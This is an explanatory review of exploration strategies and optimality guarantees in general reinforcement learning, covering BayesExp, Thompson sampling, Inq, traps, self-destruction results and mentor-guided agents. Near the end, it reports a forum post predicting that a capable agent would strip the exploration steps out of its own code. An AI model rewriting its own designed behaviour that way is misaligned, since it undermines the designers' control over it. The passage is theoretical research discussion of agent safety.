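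Leike also tested MinEP, which always takes the action expected to lower exploration potential the most. As expected, it explored more by this measure than any other algorithm tested. It also earned a reasonable amount of reward. Its regret after 10,000 steps was lower than that of UCB1, a standard bandit rule, but not lower than Thompson sampling's. Leike warns that MinEP generally doesn't earn rewards well in more complex environments such as Markov decision processes, where learning about good policies and following them can require different actions. The experiment therefore supports using exploration potential to measure exploration more than it supports using MinEP to choose actions.

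### BayesExp: exploring in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp combines a Bayes-optimal agent with the knowledge-seeking agent described earlier. At each decision, it calculates the most information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative plan for the entire horizon. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal step and then checks again. The threshold gradually falls to zero.

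The agent can explore only so often, because it has a limited amount to learn. Suppose its prior has an entropy of 2 bits and the threshold has not fallen below 0.01 bits. Each burst of exploration is expected to provide more than 0.01 bits, so the agent expects at most 200 bursts. If each lasts 459 steps, that is at most 91,800 steps, about 9 per cent of the first million. When the agent isn't exploring, it would learn little from any plan within its horizon, so its predictions about every plan are nearly right.

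This makes BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal if the threshold falls slowly enough and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, a single burst could take up a fixed share of the time elapsed so far. BayesExp can't be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because it is deterministic and finishes every burst it starts.

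### Thompson sampling: acting on a random hypothesis

Thompson sampling doesn't need a measure of information. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a version that draws a hypothesis, acts on it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. They prove that this version is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable list of environments that includes the true one.

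The thesis gives an intuition for this result. If the drawn hypothesis predicts too much reward, the agent gets less than predicted and the hypothesis loses probability. Acting on a hypothesis that predicts too little may teach the agent nothing. But the agent also keeps drawing the true hypothesis, whose probability never vanishes, and its best policy then brings more reward than the pessimistic hypothesis predicted, so the pessimistic hypothesis loses probability too. This leaves hypotheses whose best policies also work well in the real world.

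Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which a hidden path may open at some unknown time and then give the highest reward. To check the path, the agent must take two steps that give no reward. Even if the path never opens, the agent sometimes draws the hypothesis that it is open. After the first step, it would do better to turn back, but it takes the second step because it has committed to the hypothesis. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth at least 0.045 less than turning back each time, and this happens infinitely often, although ever more rarely.

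It is less clear whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues left the question open, and point out that neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other in general. Later papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter nevertheless cite Leike and colleagues' paper for the claim that it is weakly optimal.

The exploration can also sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose there are 101 arms. The first always yields 0.99, one unknown arm among the others yields 1, and the rest yield 0. Over 100 rounds, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 pulls only the first arm and loses 1 unit in total compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling loses about 50 units, because it tries about 50 other arms before it finds the one that yields 0.01 more per round than the first.

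### Inq: exploring with a probability tied to information

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that the strong standard is achievable. Their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, considers expeditions of every length. An expedition of m steps is the plan with the highest expected information gain over those steps. At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

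ρ = min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a setting that controls how inquisitive the agent is. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

For each length m, Inq considers expeditions that would start now and ones that would have started up to m − 1 steps ago, so that it has some chance of completing each one. The expeditions with these m starting times have a total probability of at most 1/(m(m + 1)), and these limits add up to 1 over all lengths. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so completing one of three steps takes three separate random choices, each with a probability of at most 1/36. This means that Inq, unlike BayesExp during a burst, is never certain to spend a long period exploring, though the approach looks inefficient.

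The proof relies on the prior's finite entropy, which limits how much information Inq can gain. If the information available from expeditions of some length stayed above a fixed amount at infinitely many steps, Inq would have at least a fixed chance of completing such an expedition each time. It would then complete infinitely many and gain infinite information, which is impossible. The available information must therefore approach zero for every length, and so must the probability of exploring. Eventually, Inq predicts the results of every plan of a given length almost correctly, including plans it doesn't follow, so its Bayes-optimal action is nearly the best one.

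For expeditions of length m, Cohen and colleagues show that the expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all the steps in one life is at most

m × η × H₀ / P(truth),

where H₀ is the entropy of the prior in nats and P(truth) is the prior probability of the true environment. If H₀ is 2, η is 1 and the truth starts with a probability of 0.01, the expected sum for one-step expeditions is at most 200. Their probability can therefore be above 0.1 on at most 20,000 steps on average. The total is finite, but it could be large.

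### Why a probability works where a fixed bonus fails

The agents in the lock-out theorem also seek information, but they add the expected information gain to the estimated reward and always take the action with the highest total. In the earlier example, such an agent gave up an uncertain but better action forever after 100 unlucky tries, when the expected information gain from another try was only about 0.005 nats.

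Inq doesn't compare the 0.005 with the difference in reward. With η at 1, it takes the uncertain action with probability 0.005 for the sake of a one-step expedition alone. Longer expeditions offer more information, and together they raise the probability to about 0.32. After 10,000 tries, the total would still be about 0.11. An unlucky start can delay the agent's return to the better action, but can't prevent it. (The theorem covers countable lists of hypotheses and not the continuous range of payoffs in this example, but the mechanism is the same.)

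The same indifference to reward makes Inq inefficient. It would explore with the same probability if the uncertain action gave far less reward than the sure one, so it has the fault that Leike's three-armed bandit illustrates. Inq avoids lasting harm to its average reward only because it eventually runs out of information to gain.

### What the guarantee assumes

Inq's guarantee requires the true environment to be on its list with a positive prior probability, and the prior to have finite entropy. It also requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Ordinary discounting with a fixed factor meets this last requirement. If the horizon kept growing, it might grow faster than the agent could learn to predict that far ahead. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they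 haven't proved it.

Inq is not computable when its list includes every computable environment, and no computable policy can be strongly optimal across that class. With a finite list, Inq is computable. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in simulated grids with one tile that dispensed a reward three times in four. On a ten-by-ten grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which often sampled a hypothesis in which the reward was beyond its six-step planning range and then moved at random. Good exploration in these grids mostly means visiting new tiles, so the tests provide little evidence about harder problems.

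An agent can also have a guarantee of this kind without using information gain. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that learns the values of its actions without first modelling its environment. If its predictor gives the truth positive weight, the agent meets a slightly weaker form of the strong standard, in which the gap eventually stays within a small chosen margin.

### An agent in a trap can count as optimal

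All these standards measure the gap from the agent's present situation. Suppose an agent destroys itself with its first action and receives zero reward from then on. Every policy then has a value of zero, so the gap is zero and the agent is asymptotically optimal.

Regret would include the loss, because it compares the agent with one that acted well from the start. But no agent can guarantee low regret if its first choice may be irreversible. In the thesis's example, the agent could be in either of two worlds. In one, action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, its regret grows in proportion to time in one of the worlds.

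Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability, which means that however badly the agent has acted, switching to the best policy regains almost all the value, and the remaining loss shrinks over time. Under this assumption and some mild conditions on discounting, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time. With a fixed discount factor, even an agent that can always get back to any state may not satisfy recoverability, because the few steps it needs to return always carry the same share of the discounted weight.

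### Why exploring everything is dangerous

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop the common assumption that agents can recover from every mistake. They prove that a strongly optimal agent in a dangerous world will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated if it eventually has no recognisable opportunity left that carries even a small fixed chance of destroying it. In the real world, this would imply a great loss of ability, since even a pen gives a person the means to do serious harm.

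The first step is to show that an agent that is optimal in every computable environment must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it carries out a plan only nine times in such a situation. Some computable world matches the real one exactly until the agent carries out the plan a tenth time, then gives the maximum reward forever. That world fits everything the agent has seen, and the agent must be optimal there too, so it can't stop at nine. The same argument applies to every other finite number.

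The second step is simple probability. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, since an agent already getting that reward would have no reason to look elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues note that BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling explore everything even without this assumption. They also prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about dangers that are available on a lasting fraction of steps.

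The theorem depends heavily on the range of environments the agent must master. If that range excluded worlds that reward a tenth attempt at self-destruction, the first step of the proof would fail. The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time first. And losing the opportunity for destruction need not be a real handicap, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge for a program that only plays chess. But the result shows that more cautious exploration alone cannot make such an agent safe as long as the guarantee still covers every computable environment.

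### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert or an existing program that people trust. The mentor chooses the action when Mentee explores, and otherwise Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action. Mentee decides how often to ask the mentor much as Inq decides how often to explore, but it seeks information about both the environment and the mentor's behavior.

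The probability of asking again approaches zero, by the same finite-entropy argument. By then, Mentee can predict the results of both the mentor's policy and its own. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would detect this and change its behaviour. In the long run, it therefore earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same situation, and possibly more. The proof requires a bounded horizon and a prior that includes both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy.

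Mentee's guarantee is weaker than Inq's, because a good option that the mentor never tries may stay undiscovered. It also doesn't make Mentee safe overall, since Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless.

In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap with a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and asked for help on about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. This comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were, although a mentor is meant to provide that kind of knowledge.

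Stronger results are possible in simpler environments. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Kosoy on environments with finitely many fully visible states. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. This method can't work in an environment where the agent never sees the same state twice.

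### Exploring only when it seems worthwhile

Another response is to give up the guarantee. *Musings on Exploration*, a forum post, argues that an agent should explore only if it believes that the action won't lead to an irreversible trap and that the information will more than make up for the lost reward. A Bayes-optimal agent already does this. It would expect added exploration to reduce its reward, so the post predicts that a capable agent would remove any exploration steps from its own code. A commenter replies that the agent would keep them if it recognised that they were useful.

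Cohen and colleagues calculate how such an agent behaves in the earlier choice between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that may start giving a reward of 1 at an unknown step. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and initially believes the second action has a 1/2 chance of never giving a reward and a 1/4 chance of giving one from the start. Trying the second action once and returning to the first if it fails has a value of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, the probability that the second action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the second action again.

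If the second action starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent loses half of its possible reward from then on. But it had given this kind of outcome a probability below 1 per cent, and trying the action would have reduced its reward. The agent would have even more reason to stop trying the second action if that action might destroy it. Letting the agent stop seems a better way to handle danger than requiring it to keep trying everything.

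However, it works only as well as the agent's belief. An agent with a dogmatic prior would avoid harmless actions forever. The post accepts this and suggests that the agent defer to a human early on. Later, it expects most false traps to leave evidence elsewhere. For example, people can learn from smaller tests and models that firing a nuclear arsenal is dangerous. A commenter objects that some hypotheses predict everything correctly up to a critical moment and differ only then, so earlier evidence can't help.

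The same commenter points out that whether a world contains a trap depends on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to permanent success with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.5, and each otherwise leads to permanent failure. If the outcomes are truly random, A is the best choice. If some hidden fact determines them, an agent that takes A faces the same odds but has a 30 per cent chance of permanent regret. The agent can do well by its own beliefs in both cases, but it can also match an agent that knew the truth only if the outcomes are random.

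Sometimes an agent has no good basis for assigning a probability to traps. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies a two-armed bandit that may be safe or risky. The agent assigns probabilities to how often each arm gives a reward, but not to whether the bandit is risky, and it chooses the arm with the best worst-case value. This protects it from a prior that gives danger too low a probability. But choosing by the worst case can also make an agent refuse a harmless action because one hypothesis, however improbable, predicts disaster.

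Most agents also can't follow the Bayes-optimal policy exactly, because it takes too much computation. The commenter says this is why we use methods such as Thompson sampling, which runs efficiently when there are finitely many hypotheses and each is a small Markov decision process. But Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and takes the best action under it, ignoring how bad that action would be under the others. If an agent using it thinks an action has a 5 per cent chance of being excellent and a 95 per cent chance of being fatal, it has a 5 per cent chance of taking that action.
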